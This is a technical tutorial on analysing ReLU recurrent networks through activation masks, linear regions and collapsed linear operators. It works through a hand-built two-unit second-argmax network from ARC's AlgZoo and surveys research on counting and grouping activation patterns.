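# Piecewise-linear analysis of ReLU recurrent networks

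## ReLU recurrent networks and why a fixed activation pattern makes them linear

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries information from each step to the next in its hidden state, a list of numbers with one entry for each hidden unit (an artificial neuron inside the network). At every step, the network computes a new hidden state from the current one and the next element of the input, using the same weights each time. After the last element, a separate set of weights turns the hidden state into an output. Engineers use these networks to forecast time series, and neuroscientists use them to model the activity of brain circuits.

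Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are good, but the resulting weights rarely have an obvious meaning. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, call recurrent networks "black boxes" for this reason. They also note that a recurrent network is formally a discrete-time dynamical system, meaning a rule that maps each state to the next, so the mathematics of dynamical systems applies to it. For most activation functions, that mathematics yields only approximate answers, but the commonly used ReLU allows exact ones.

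That type is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its graph consists of two straight half-lines that meet at zero. A recurrent network of ReLU units follows the equation

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W h_t + U x_t + b), with output V h_T.

Here x_t is the input at step t, counting from x_0, and h_t is the hidden state, with h_0 = 0. The matrix W holds the weights between hidden units, U holds the weights from the input, b is a constant bias vector, and V maps the final state h_T to the output. The ReLU acts on each entry of the vector separately.

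Everything in this equation except the ReLU is linear or affine. A map is linear if the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs, and if scaling an input scales its output by the same factor; an affine map is a linear map plus a constant. The ReLU does not preserve sums, since ReLU(1) + ReLU(-1) is 1 but ReLU(1 - 1) is 0. This nonlinearity gives the network its range of behaviour. In *Graph rules for recurrent neural network dynamics*, Curto and Morrison (2023) describe a three-neuron network whose units fire one after another in a repeating cycle, and note that without the threshold the system would be linear and could not settle into such a cycle.

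### Replacing the ReLU with a mask

If a unit's input is 3, the ReLU returns 3, which is 1 times the input. If the input is -3, the ReLU returns 0, which is 0 times the input. For any particular number, then, the ReLU does the same thing as multiplication by 1 or by 0. Write down the right multiplier for each hidden unit, place these multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix with zeros everywhere else, and the equation becomes

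h_{t+1} = D_{t+1}(W h_t + U x_t + b).

The matrix D_{t+1} is the mask for that step, and the two equations give identical hidden states. Linearization is usually only approximate. For a smooth activation function such as the hyperbolic tangent, it replaces the curve with a tangent line, and the error grows with distance from the point of contact. With a ReLU, the error stays at zero until a unit's input changes sign. If the input is exactly zero, a mask value of either 0 or 1 gives the same result, and Eisenmann and colleagues use 0 by convention.

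The nonlinearity has not gone away, of course. It now sits in the choice of mask, because D_{t+1} depends on h_t and x_t. But suppose that the masks for a whole run are known. Substituting the first step into the second gives

h_2 = D_2 W D_1 U x_0 + D_2 U x_1 + D_2 W D_1 b + D_2 b.

The factors in front of x_0 and x_1 are products of constant matrices, and the last two terms do not involve the input. The final state is therefore an affine function of the inputs, and a linear one if b is zero. The same substitution works for any number of steps. *Mad Max* (2018), which studies deep networks as compositions of piecewise-affine maps, uses the same construction for recurrent networks. It writes each step as an input-dependent matrix times the value before activation, then unrolls the steps in time to get an exact formula for the output.

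The activation pattern at a time step lists which hidden units are active (above zero) and which are inactive (clipped to zero by the ReLU). The mask is this list in matrix form, and the masks D_1, ..., D_T over an input sequence form the pattern sequence. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), a paper on converting networks into explicit rules, describes an active unit as "firing", with slope 1, and an inactive unit as not firing, with slope 0.

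A linear region is the set of all inputs, or of all states, that share one activation pattern or pattern sequence. The network is a single linear or affine map throughout the region. Two regions meet at an activation boundary, where some unit's input is zero. *REALM* (2026) describes each region of a feedforward network, which has no loops, as an intersection of finitely many half-spaces, so the region is convex with flat sides. The same holds for a recurrent network, because T time steps are equivalent to T layers that share their weights. Within one region, every unit's input is an affine function of the sequence, so the condition that a unit stays active or inactive is a single linear inequality.

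With d hidden units, there are 2^d possible masks at each step and up to 2^(dT) pattern sequences over T steps. Two units and two steps, for example, allow up to 16 sequences. Many sequences may never occur for any input, but the number possible grows so quickly that examining the regions of a large network one at a time would be impractical.

### A network with two units

The running example comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment non-profit, released in January 2026. One family of these networks performs the second-argmax task, which is to report the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The network outputs one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is its answer. For a sequence of two numbers, the correct answer is the position of the smaller one.

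ARC trained a network with two hidden units on this short version and worked out from its weights why it succeeds. That analysis led to a cleaner network, built by hand, that is right every time. Its weights are these:

- U = (1, -1), so that the input enters unit 1 with a plus sign and unit 2 with a minus sign.
- W has the rows (-1, 1) and (1, -1), so that each unit inhibits itself and excites the other.
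- V has the rows (1, -1) and (-1, 1), so that unit 1 votes for the first position and unit 2 for the second.

The network has no bias, so it has ten parameters in all. For the input (1.0, 0.6), the second-largest number is 0.6, so the correct answer is the second position.

| Step | Input | Value before clipping | Diagonal of the mask | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | (1.0, -1.0) | (1, 0) | h_1 = (1, 0) |
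| 2 | 0.6 | (-0.4, 0.4) | (0, 1) | h_2 = (0, 0.4) |

The hidden state starts at zero, so only the input contributes in the first step, and the ReLU sets unit 2 to zero. In the second step, W h_1 is (-1, 1) and the new input adds (0.6, -0.6), which gives (-0.4, 0.4). The ReLU then sets unit 1 to zero and leaves unit 2 at 0.4, the amount by which the first number exceeds the second. Multiplying by V gives the output (-0.4, 0.4). The second entry is larger, so the network picks the second position.

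The pattern sequence of this run is "only unit 1, then only unit 2". Any other input with the same pattern sequence is multiplied by the same matrices. For example, doubling both inputs doubles every entry in the table except the masks. The same holds for any positive factor because the network has no bias. As ARC observes, rays through the origin therefore separate the linear pieces in the plane of possible inputs.

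### Eigenvalues, singular values and spectral radius

Inside a region, the analysis concerns an ordinary matrix, and three standard quantities from linear algebra describe how that matrix changes a state.

If a matrix multiplies a nonzero vector by a number without otherwise changing it, that number is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The example matrix W turns (1, -1) into (-2, 2), so -2 is an eigenvalue, and it turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), so the other eigenvalue is 0. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in which case the state rotates as it grows or shrinks.

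The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, here 2. Applying the same matrix repeatedly eventually shrinks every state toward zero if the spectral radius is below 1, and makes some states grow without limit if it is above 1.

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which one application of it stretches inputs along its principal directions. The largest is the maximum factor by which it can stretch any vector. The singular values of W are 2 and 0, which equal the absolute values of its eigenvalues because W is symmetric.

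Masking changes the spectral radius and the largest singular value, and it can make them differ. Suppose that only unit 1 is active after the step. The matrix acting on the state is then DW, with rows (-1, 1) and (0, 0). Its spectral radius is 1, half that of W, while its largest singular value is √2, about 1.41. W alone would double the size of the state at each step along one direction. This never happens in the run above, because the ReLU sets one of the two units to zero at each step.

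### What the analysis is for, and where it comes from

The purpose of this analysis is to explain a trained network from its weights. Running the network on many examples gives a good estimate of how often it is right, but each run checks only one input. With a linear formula for a region, comparing the coefficients can prove that the answer is correct for every input in that region. By ARC's demanding standard, an explanation of a model amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning one deduced from the model's weights and structure rather than from sampled runs. For the trained two-unit network, ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 with a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

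ARC does not claim that this approach scales by itself. It checked the linear pieces of the two-unit network almost one by one, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. For larger networks, the approach is attractive only if a modest number of activation patterns accounts for most of the network's behavior, which has to be established for each network.

Alston Householder used the rectifier in 1941 as a mathematical abstraction of nerve networks, and Curto and Morrison trace threshold-linear units in neural modelling back at least to work by Hartline and Ratliff in 1958. The function suits neurons because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, a requirement that McCreesh, Nozari and Cortés (2024) build into their derivation of the model in *Linear-Threshold Network Models for Describing and Analyzing Brain Dynamics*. Piecewise-linear units were already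 the most popular choice in deep learning when Durstewitz (2017) introduced the piecewise-linear recurrent neural network, or PLRNN, in *A state space approach for piecewise-linear recurrent neural networks* and fitted it to brain recordings from rats performing a memory task. He chose these units partly because they make fixed points (states that the network maps to themselves) easier to find and analyse, and later work on PLRNNs supplied algorithms that search for fixed points and cycles in larger networks. In 2026 Martin Keane applied the same approach to *AlgZoo*, a set of models that ARC published as test cases for interpretability. Commenting on the release, he derived masks for its 432-parameter second-argmax network and multiplied the masked steps together.

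The PLRNN papers need a small translation. Their state, z, holds the values before clipping, so the mask stands to the right of the weight matrix:

z_{t+1} = A z_t + W D_t z_t + U x_t + b.

The diagonal matrix A gives each unit a memory of its own value, even while the unit is inactive. If we omit A and define h_t as D_t z_t, the equation describes this section's network, with the state recorded before the ReLU instead of after it. This justifies the statement in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) that a PLRNN "is simply a ReLU-based RNN". Results about one family usually carry over to the other, though A and the position of the mask both matter when calculating eigenvalues.

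We first find the pattern sequence, which records the units that are active at each step, for a chosen class of inputs. We then multiply the masked weight matrices into a single matrix, the collapsed operator, which maps the state at one step to the state several steps later. Its eigenvalues and singular values show which directions it preserves, amplifies or suppresses. Finally, we check how far an input or a state can move before some unit's input crosses zero and a different matrix applies.

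## Deriving which units are active at each step

Before multiplying any matrices, we need the masks, which record which units are active at each step. The simplest way to get them is to run the network and write down the active units. This takes the least work but covers only one input. For simple inputs, we can work them out from the weights alone. We can also propose a sequence of patterns and check whether any input produces it.

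### Recording the pattern from a run

At each step, the network computes the values before clipping,

a_{t+1} = W h_t + U x_t + b.

The signs of the pre-activations at step t+1 give the mask D_{t+1}. This works for networks of any size, with or without biases, and adds almost no computation to the run. Many runs also show how often each sequence of masks occurs, which matters for explaining the network's accuracy on typical inputs. The pre-activation values are worth keeping as well as their signs, because a unit at 0.001 is much closer to switching off than a unit at 3, and rounding errors alone can flip the sign of a value very close to zero.

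Recording random runs cannot show that a sequence never occurs. If a sequence has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 random runs will miss it about 37% of the time. Such rare cases can matter, since the two-unit network that ARC trained fails about as rarely. The problem gets worse for longer inputs. According to *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Balestriero and LeCun showed in 2024 that uniform sampling becomes exponentially inefficient at finding small regions as the number of input dimensions grows.

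### Deriving the pattern from the weights

Suppose the network has no biases and receives a single positive number c at the first step, followed by zeros. The first values before clipping are Uc, so the units with positive input weights are active and the rest are inactive. The next values before clipping are W D_1 U c. Because c is positive, it scales the values at every step without changing their signs, so the signs depend only on the weights.

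This holds for any input sequence. If b = 0, multiplying all the inputs by the same positive number c leaves every mask unchanged. To prove it, suppose that the change has multiplied the state h_t by c. This is true at the start, where h_0 = 0. The next values before clipping are then

W(c h_t) + U(c x_t) = c(W h_t + U x_t),

which is c times the old values. A positive factor does not change signs, so the mask is the same as before. And since ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for positive c, the next state is also c times the old one, so the argument repeats at every step.

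Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove the same property for feedforward networks. Each region is then a cone, meaning it contains the whole ray from the origin through each of its points. The proof fails with biases because b does not grow with the inputs. Hanin and Rolnick note that networks with very small biases still behave almost this way except near the origin, but that biases grow during training. A recurrent network adds its bias at every step, so the bias can decide the pattern once the effect of even a large impulse has faded.

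In a network without biases, two runs, one with an input of 1 and one with an input of -1, are therefore enough to learn the pattern after any single impulse. Both are needed because a negative impulse activates a different set of units at the first step, and swapping the active and inactive units in one pattern sequence does not necessarily give the other.

In the hand-built two-unit network, 10 means that only unit 1 is active and 01 means that only unit 2 is. A positive impulse c gives h_1 = (c, 0). The next values before clipping are (-c, c), so h_2 = (0, c). The values before clipping are then (c, -c), so h_3 = (c, 0), which is the same as h_1. The pattern therefore repeats 10, 01 for as long as the network runs. It is predictable even though it changes at every step, so an analyst who looked only for patterns that settle down would miss it.

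The scaling argument also helps when two inputs are nonzero. Suppose the network receives positive numbers p and q at two given positions and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying both by the same positive factor doesn't change which units are active at any step, so the pattern sequence depends only on the ratio of p to q. We can therefore set p = 1 - s and q = s and let s run from 0 to 1, which produces every ratio exactly once and reduces the two-dimensional set of inputs to a line segment.

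Qi and colleagues give an exact procedure for finding every change of pattern along a line segment. At the first layer, each unit's value before clipping is an affine function of s, so it crosses zero at most once, and the procedure cuts the segment at each crossing. The first layer's mask is constant within each piece, so the next layer's values are also affine in s there, and the procedure cuts again where they cross zero. Qi and colleagues wrote the procedure for feedforward networks, but it doesn't require the layers to have different weights, so it also applies to a recurrent network unrolled over its time steps.

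For the two-unit network with inputs (1 - s, s), the first-step values are 1 - s and -(1 - s), which do not cross zero inside the segment. The second-step values are 2s - 1 and 1 - 2s, which both cross zero at s = 1/2. The sequence of active units is 10, 01 if the first number is larger and 10, 10 if the second is larger. Ties aside, these are the only two sequences for positive inputs, and each corresponds to one of the two correct answers.

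### Testing whether a sequence can occur

For more general inputs, we can choose a pattern sequence and ask whether any input has it. Stack all the inputs x_0, ..., x_{T-1} into one long vector x, and fix the proposed masks D_1, ..., D_T. The values before clipping at the first step are a_1 = U x_0 + b, which is an affine function of x. After that, the proposed masks give

a_{t+1} = W D_t a_t + U x_t + b.

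If a_t has the form A_t x + c_t, where A_t is a constant matrix and c_t a constant vector, then a_{t+1} has the same form, with

A_{t+1} = W D_t A_t + U E_t and c_{t+1} = W D_t c_t + b.

Here E_t is the matrix that picks x_t out of x.

The proposed sequence gives one linear inequality for each unit at each step, so d units and T steps give dT inequalities. Entry i of A_t x + c_t must be positive if the sequence has unit i active at step t, and negative if it has the unit inactive. Leaving out exact zeros excludes the boundaries between regions.

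Any input that has the proposed pattern satisfies all the inequalities. Conversely, suppose that some x satisfies them all. The inequalities for step 1 imply that the network's first mask on x is D_1. The formula for a_2 is therefore correct for x, so the inequalities for step 2 imply that the second mask is D_2, and so on through the last step. The sequence can therefore occur, away from boundaries, exactly when the inequalities have a solution. Finding one is a linear program, a standard problem with fast algorithms.

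Linear programming software normally uses "at least zero" instead of "greater than zero". In a network without biases, the all-zero input makes every value zero, which satisfies all these inequalities, so the test accepts every sequence. We can avoid this by requiring values of at least 1 for active units and at most -1 for inactive units. This excludes no genuine sequence, because any input that satisfies the strict inequalities can be scaled up to meet the stronger ones. With biases, we can instead maximise the smallest distance from zero and check that the result is positive.

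In the hand-built network, most of the 16 nominal two-step sequences fail this test. The first-step values are x_0 and -x_0. One is the negative of the other, so exactly one unit is active unless x_0 is zero. Whichever unit that is, W h_1 comes out as (-x_0, x_0), and the second-step values are x_1 - x_0 and x_0 - x_1. Again one is the negative of the other. Four sequences remain:

| Pattern sequence | Inputs that produce it | Final state h_2 | Share of random inputs |
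|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | x_0 > 0 and x_1 > x_0 | (x_1 - x_0, 0) | 1/8 |
| 10, 01 | x_0 > 0 and x_1 < x_0 | (0, x_0 - x_1) | 3/8 |
| 01, 10 | x_0 < 0 and x_1 > x_0 | (x_1 - x_0, 0) | 3/8 |
| 01, 01 | x_0 < 0 and x_1 < x_0 | (0, x_0 - x_1) | 1/8 |

The values in the last column come from the angles of the four wedges in the plane of inputs, assuming the two input numbers are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. In each of the other 12 sequences, the units are both active or both inactive at some step. They cannot both be active, because a number and its negative cannot both be positive. They are both inactive only if the number is zero, which puts the input on a boundary.

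Running this test on every nominal sequence would take far too long for a larger network. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, avoid most of this work for feedforward networks by building the patterns one layer at a time. After choosing the active units in a layer, their algorithm checks whether the inequalities collected so far have a solution. If they have none, adding more inequalities cannot create one, so the algorithm drops every continuation of that pattern. In the two-unit network, the inequalities for having both units active at step 1 have no solution, so a single test rules out four of the 16 sequences.

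The algorithm's second shortcut applies to units that stay active or stay inactive over the whole permitted range of inputs. For each unit, two linear programs find the largest and smallest values it can take before the ReLU over that range. If both have the same sign, the algorithm tries only one state for that unit instead of two, which halves the number of combinations in its layer.

The permitted input range also affects the test's result. Preto and Finger analyze a small network whose first layer has the values (4/3)x_1 - x_2 and x_1 - x_2 + 1/2, where the inputs x_1 and x_2 are both between 0 and 1. No permitted input makes the first value positive and the second negative, because that requires x_1 > 1.5. Without the limits on the inputs, x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 2.6 produce this pattern. An analyst who knows which inputs the network will receive should therefore add those limits to the inequalities.

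Qi and colleagues use a different method in two and three dimensions. Their program starts inside one region, finds its boundaries, crosses each one into a neighbouring region, and continues until it finds no new regions. The amount of computation then depends mainly on how many regions exist within the chosen area, and much less on how many are theoretically possible.

### How many sequences occur

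With 16 units and 10 steps, there are 2^160 (about 1.5 × 10^48) conceivable sequences of active and inactive units. Listing the sequences that actually occur is feasible only if there are far fewer of them.

In the worst case, it is still enormous. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes a network with one input and four units per layer whose output has 4^L linear pieces after L layers. Even a single layer of n units can approach 2^n regions. But this requires a large number of inputs. Each unit in a first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and m such boundaries in n dimensions create at most

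C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. With 96 units and two inputs, the formula gives 4,657 regions, while the number of nominal patterns is 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28.

Deeper networks can exceed this figure because the boundaries of later units bend wherever they meet the boundary of an earlier one. Hanin and Rolnick show that on average they do not, using a bound that does not include depth. For feedforward networks with random weights and biases that satisfy certain conditions, the average number of regions per unit volume of input space is at most about N^n/n!, up to a constant raised to the power n, where N is the total number of units and n is the number of inputs.

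With one input, a unit creates many regions only if its value crosses zero many times as the input changes. This requires either very steep slopes or a bias at just the right height, and random weights seldom produce either. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), an earlier paper by the same authors, finds that each unit adds a roughly constant number of regions along a line, so the total grows in proportion to the number of units.

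The theorem does not directly apply to recurrent networks, because it requires that no two weights be tied and a recurrent network uses the same W and U at every step. As a rough guide, 16 units over 10 steps count as 160 units with 10 inputs, for which N^n/n! is about 3 × 10^15. This is a tiny fraction of 10^48, but still far too many patterns for anyone to read through. The estimate grows quickly with sequence length because a longer sequence adds inputs as well as units. Along a line, the estimate is only about 160, which is why it helps to restrict the analysis to simple inputs, such as two numbers in fixed positions.

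Counts in actual networks are similarly far below the maximum, as these examples show. All of them are feedforward networks.

| Network | Inputs | Nominal patterns | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 10 units, random weights (Preto and Finger) | 10, each from 0 to 1 | 1.1 × 10^15 | at most 1,852 |
| 10 layers of 5 units, random weights (Preto and Finger) | 5, each from 0 to 1 | 1.1 × 10^15 | at most 228 |
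| 3 layers of 32 units, untrained (Qi and colleagues) | 2, each from -1 to 1 | 8 × 10^28 | about 1,151 |
| The same, trained on 200 randomly labelled points | 2, each from -1 to 1 | 8 × 10^28 | about 2,436 |
| The same, trained on 10,000 randomly labelled points | 2, each from -1 to 1 | 8 × 10^28 | about 41 |
| 3 layers of 32 units, untrained (Qi and colleagues) | 3, each from -1 to 1 | 8 × 10^28 | about 12,657 |

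Preto and Finger observe that the count rises slowly as layers are added and sharply as layers are widened. If that carried over to recurrent networks, adding time steps would increase the count less than adding hidden units. However, their wider networks also had more inputs, so the experiments do not separate the effect of width from that of the number of inputs.

The effect of training on the number of regions is less clear. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks of 96 units to memorise data with random labels, a task in which having many regions should help. The count never changed by more than a small constant factor. Qi and colleagues found the same modest growth with a few hundred points, but with 10,000 points the count fell from about 1,150 to about 41. Those networks had also failed to form a useful decision boundary, and Hanin and Rolnick's trend also broke down when the task was too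 hard for the network to learn. The count also depends on the optimizer. With 5,000 points, it was 452 after 10,000 epochs (passes through the data) under the standard settings and 962 with plain gradient descent. A low count can therefore mean that a network has found a simple solution or that it has learned very little, and its accuracy is needed to distinguish the two.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes that papers use several non-equivalent definitions of a region, only some of which require it to be connected or convex. The main difference is between counting activation patterns and counting the distinct linear pieces of the output. The two-unit network has four regions by the first definition and one by the second. In all four rows of the table of its sequences, V h_2 equals (x_1 - x_0, x_0 - x_1), so the output is a single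 linear function of the inputs, although the hidden state is not. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the pattern count is always at least as large as the count of linear pieces. They also show that in feedforward networks, different patterns rarely give the same linear function unless a whole layer is inactive. The two-unit network is an exception because its designers chose its weights by hand.

### Grouping patterns that are too many to read

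Enumerating activation patterns takes less computation when the weight matrices are low-rank, and researchers can also train a network with few ReLU units from the start. For an existing network with thousands of patterns, the remaining option is to treat some of them as one pattern.

Merging two sequences doesn't change the output if they give the same linear map from input to output. For example, the two-unit network's real sequence on the input (0.6, 1.0) is 10, 10. Applying the masks for 10, 01 instead gives a final state of (0, -0.4), which no ReLU could produce, rather than the correct (0.4, 0). V maps both states to the same output, (0.4, -0.4). One sequence is enough to explain this network's output for all inputs, but studying its hidden state requires all four.

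In most trained networks, merging introduces an error. Suppose two mask sequences differ in one unit at one step, and that the unit's value before clipping is a. The wrong mask either removes a positive a or lets a negative a through, so the state is off by the absolute value of a in that unit. Later matrices amplify or shrink this error. Merging is therefore safest when the inputs lie close to the boundary between the two regions, or when the unit has little effect on later steps.

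*REALM* groups patterns by similarity. It first trains a "student" network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original deep network, because a single hidden layer produces far fewer patterns. It then writes each input's pattern as a list of zeros and ones and groups the lists into a chosen number of clusters. When it measures the distance from an input's pattern to a cluster's centre, it gives extra weight to differences in the units that are active for that input. Each cluster has its own linear model, and a prediction is an average of these models' outputs, weighted towards the nearest clusters. *REALM* also trains a separate classifier to predict an input's cluster from its features, so that a reader can see why the input belongs to that cluster.

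The student only approximates the original network, and because each cluster is a union of regions with different affine maps, the student is only approximately affine within a cluster. The paper supports this approximation with the accuracy of the final predictions, which is indirect evidence because a model can predict the right labels without matching the network's linear maps. Using more clusters improves the approximation, but in the idealised case that the paper analyses, it can also make small changes to an input more likely to move it to another cluster. For a recurrent network, a distance that treats all steps alike is also a problem, because a unit that differs at step 1 can affect every later step, while a difference at the last step affects only the output.

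Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, shorten the pattern. They select a path, a connected set of hidden units that contributes strongly to the answer, and ignore the state of all the others. Each path has its own linear model, which applies to every input that activates all the units in the path, so one model can cover many full patterns. The authors argue that this gives more consistent explanations, because a full pattern can combine paths that favour opposite answers. But an explanation based on a single path leaves out the contributions of the other active units, which are needed to prove that the answer is correct.

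## Multiplying the steps into one linear operator

Once the masks are known, substituting each step into the next gives a single formula for the whole run. Its matrix products get long, so we give them a symbol. The collapsed operator from step s to step T is

Φ(s, T) = D_T W D_{T-1} W ... D_{s+1} W.

It multiplies the state h_s to give the part of h_T that comes from it. The rightmost factor acts first, so the masks run backwards in time from left to right. When s = T there is nothing to multiply, and Φ(T, T) is the identity matrix I. The final state is then

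h_T = Φ(0, T) h_0 + sum over s from 0 to T-1 of Φ(s+1, T) D_{s+1}(U x_s + b).

For T = 1, the formula is the network's equation. Suppose it holds for some T. The next step multiplies h_T by D_{T+1} W, which turns every Φ(s, T) into Φ(s, T+1), and then adds D_{T+1}(U x_T + b). Because Φ(T+1, T+1) = I, this is the term the sum gains when T increases by one. The formula therefore holds for T+1 and, by induction, for every length.

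### What each input contributes

The network starts from h_0 = 0, so the first term vanishes. Without biases, the rest is a sum with one term for each input:

h_T = K_0 x_0 + K_1 x_1 + ... + K_{T-1} x_{T-1}, where K_s = Φ(s+1, T) D_{s+1} U.

Read from right to left, the factors of K_s apply in order: U feeds the input to the hidden units, D_{s+1} sets to zero the contribution of any unit inactive at that step, and Φ(s+1, T) carries the result to the end of the sequence. Multiplying by V gives the effect on the output scores. Baraniuk, Wang and Balestriero, in *A Max-Affine Spline Perspective of Recurrent Neural Networks*, interpret these coefficients as an input-specific template, so that a score measures how well the input matches the template.

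If no unit were ever clipped, K_s would be W^(T-s-1) U. *HadamRNN* (2025), a paper on recurrent networks whose W is orthogonal and so preserves the length of every vector, notes that such a linear network retains an input equally well whenever it arrives. With ReLU units, each mask can remove part of an input's contribution but cannot enlarge it, so early inputs may fade or vanish even though W preserves length. *HadamRNN* finds no equally simple formula for the ReLU case and uses a first-order approximation to the effect of changing an input. The approximation is exact as long as the change keeps the network in the same linear region.

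With only two nonzero inputs, p at position i and q at a later position j, the sum has two terms, which we can group as

h_T = Φ(j+1, T) D_{j+1}(W Φ(i+1, j) D_{i+1} U p + U q).

Martin Keane's code for the 432-parameter network uses this grouping. It stores the factor in front of p as one vector for each gap between the two positions, and Φ(j+1, T) as a separate matrix for each pair of positions.

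K_s x_s is the input's share of the final state under the masks of that run. The input alone might produce a different state, because the masks also depend on the other inputs. In the two-unit network with input (1.0, 0.6), the first number contributes (0, 1.0) and the second contributes (0, -0.6), which sum to the final state (0, 0.4). If we replace the first number with zero and run the network again, the final state is (0.6, 0), not (0, -0.6).

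### The two-unit network in all four regions

Take the sequence 01, 10 in the hand-built network. The first mask reduces U = (1, -1) to (0, -1). W turns this into (-1, 1), and the second mask leaves (-1, 0), which is the coefficient of x_0. The second input passes through only one mask, so its coefficient is (1, 0). The final state is therefore (x_1 - x_0, 0), and V maps it to (x_1 - x_0, x_0 - x_1). The same calculation for the other three possible sequences completes this table:

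| Pattern sequence | Φ(0, 2), row by row | Coefficient of x_0 in h_2 | Coefficient of x_1 in h_2 | Output V h_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | (1, -1), (0, 0) | (-1, 0) | (1, 0) | (x_1 - x_0, x_0 - x_1) |
| 10, 01 | (0, 0), (-1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, -1) | (x_1 - x_0, x_0 - x_1) |
| 01, 10 | (1, -1), (0, 0) | (-1, 0) | (1, 0) | (x_1 - x_0, x_0 - x_1) |
| 01, 01 | (0, 0), (-1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, -1) | (x_1 - x_0, x_0 - x_1) |

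The first score is larger exactly when x_0 < x_1, and the second is larger exactly when x_1 < x_0. The network is therefore right on every input except a tie, which has no right answer.

The outputs agree because ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z) = z for every number z. At each step, the two units receive z and -z, and the ReLU leaves either (z, 0) or (0, -z). In both cases, the first entry minus the second is z. W and V both send (1, 1) to zero, so they use the state only through this difference. The ReLU therefore discards no information that the next step or the output depends on.

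Training did not produce this exact cancellation. In the network that ARC trained, the second score minus the first is a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1, where the positive coefficients a_0 and a_1 differ between six regions. In four of them, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the answer is right. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the line where the scores tie by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each region. The two resulting wedges of wrong answers together take up about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π, which gives the error rate of 1 in 13,000.

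### Biases as a constant coordinate

A bias enters the formula at every step, and its total contribution to the final state is

β = sum over s from 0 to T-1 of Φ(s+1, T) D_{s+1} b.

If the same mask D applies at every step, this becomes (I + DW + (DW)^2 + ... + (DW)^{T-1}) D b. Eisenmann and colleagues include the PLRNN version of this sum in their formula for a trajectory inside a single region.

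Keeping β separate is often clearest, but we can also put it inside the operator. Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, model biases with an extra node whose value is always 1. In matrix form, we append a 1 to the state vector, then add b to W as an extra column and a bottom row of zeros ending in 1. The mask gets a permanent 1 for the new coordinate, and U gets a row of zeros. Every step is now linear in the extended state, and the product of the extended matrices has Φ(0, T) in its upper left block and β in its last column.

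As an example, give both units of the hand-built network a bias of 0.1 and use the input (1.0, 0.6) again. The masks remain 10 and 01. The matrices for the two steps, with their rows in order, are

- step 1: (-1, 1, 0.1), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1)
- step 2: (0, 0, 0), (1, -1, 0.1), (0, 0, 1)

Multiplying the second matrix by the first gives the rows (0, 0, 0), (-1, 1, 0.2) and (0, 0, 1). The first two entries of the last column are what the biases add to the final state, (0, 0.2). Running the network confirms this, with h_1 = (1.1, 0) and h_2 = (0, 0.6). Without biases, h_2 is (0, 0.4).

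The longer matrix always has an additional eigenvalue of 1, which comes from the constant coordinate and is unrelated to the network's memory. Its singular values also depend on the size of b as well as on how much Φ stretches the state. Spectral calculations should therefore use the block Φ alone.

### Masks before or after the weights

Φ is a product of factors of the form D W, which apply the weights first and then the mask. In a PLRNN, the state z_t holds the values before clipping, so the mask comes first, and one step multiplies z_t by A + W D_t. A shallow PLRNN has two weight matrices with the mask between them, and one step multiplies z_t by A + W_1 D_t W_2.

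Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) make the same choice of state in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, a standard reference on why training signals explode or vanish over long sequences. They state that it is equivalent to the more familiar version with the activation function on the outside. Differentiating their equation gives W times a diagonal matrix, but their printed formula has the transpose of W. This does not affect their bounds, because transposing a matrix changes neither its eigenvalues nor its largest singular value, but anyone who copied the formula into code would get the wrong operator.

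Suppose A = 0. For a single mask D, the matrices D W and W D have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If D W v = λv with λ and v nonzero, let u = W v. Then W D u = W(D W v) = λu, and u is nonzero because D u = λv is nonzero. Swapping D and W in this argument proves the converse.

Their singular values can differ. D W keeps the incoming weights of the active units, while W D keeps their outgoing weights. In the hand-built network these are the same numbers because W is symmetric, so consider a W with rows (-1, 1/2) and (2, -1), and a mask that leaves only unit 1 active:

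| Matrix | Rows | Eigenvalues | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D W | (-1, 1/2), (0, 0) | -1 and 0 | √1.25, about 1.12 |
| W D | (-1, 0), (2, 0) | -1 and 0 | √5, about 2.24 |

*Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023) uses the two orders interchangeably in contraction analysis, which tests whether different trajectories of a network converge. This is safe for conditions that hold in both orders, but a description of how far one step stretches the state must specify which state.

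Over several steps, the operators also differ in the masks they contain. The PLRNN operator from z_s to z_T contains D_s but not D_T, because D_T has not yet acted on z_T, while Φ(s, T) contains D_T but not D_s. Their eigenvalues are guaranteed to agree when D_s = D_T, as happens after a complete cycle. Otherwise, comparing published eigenvalues with those of Φ may mean comparing products that contain different masks.

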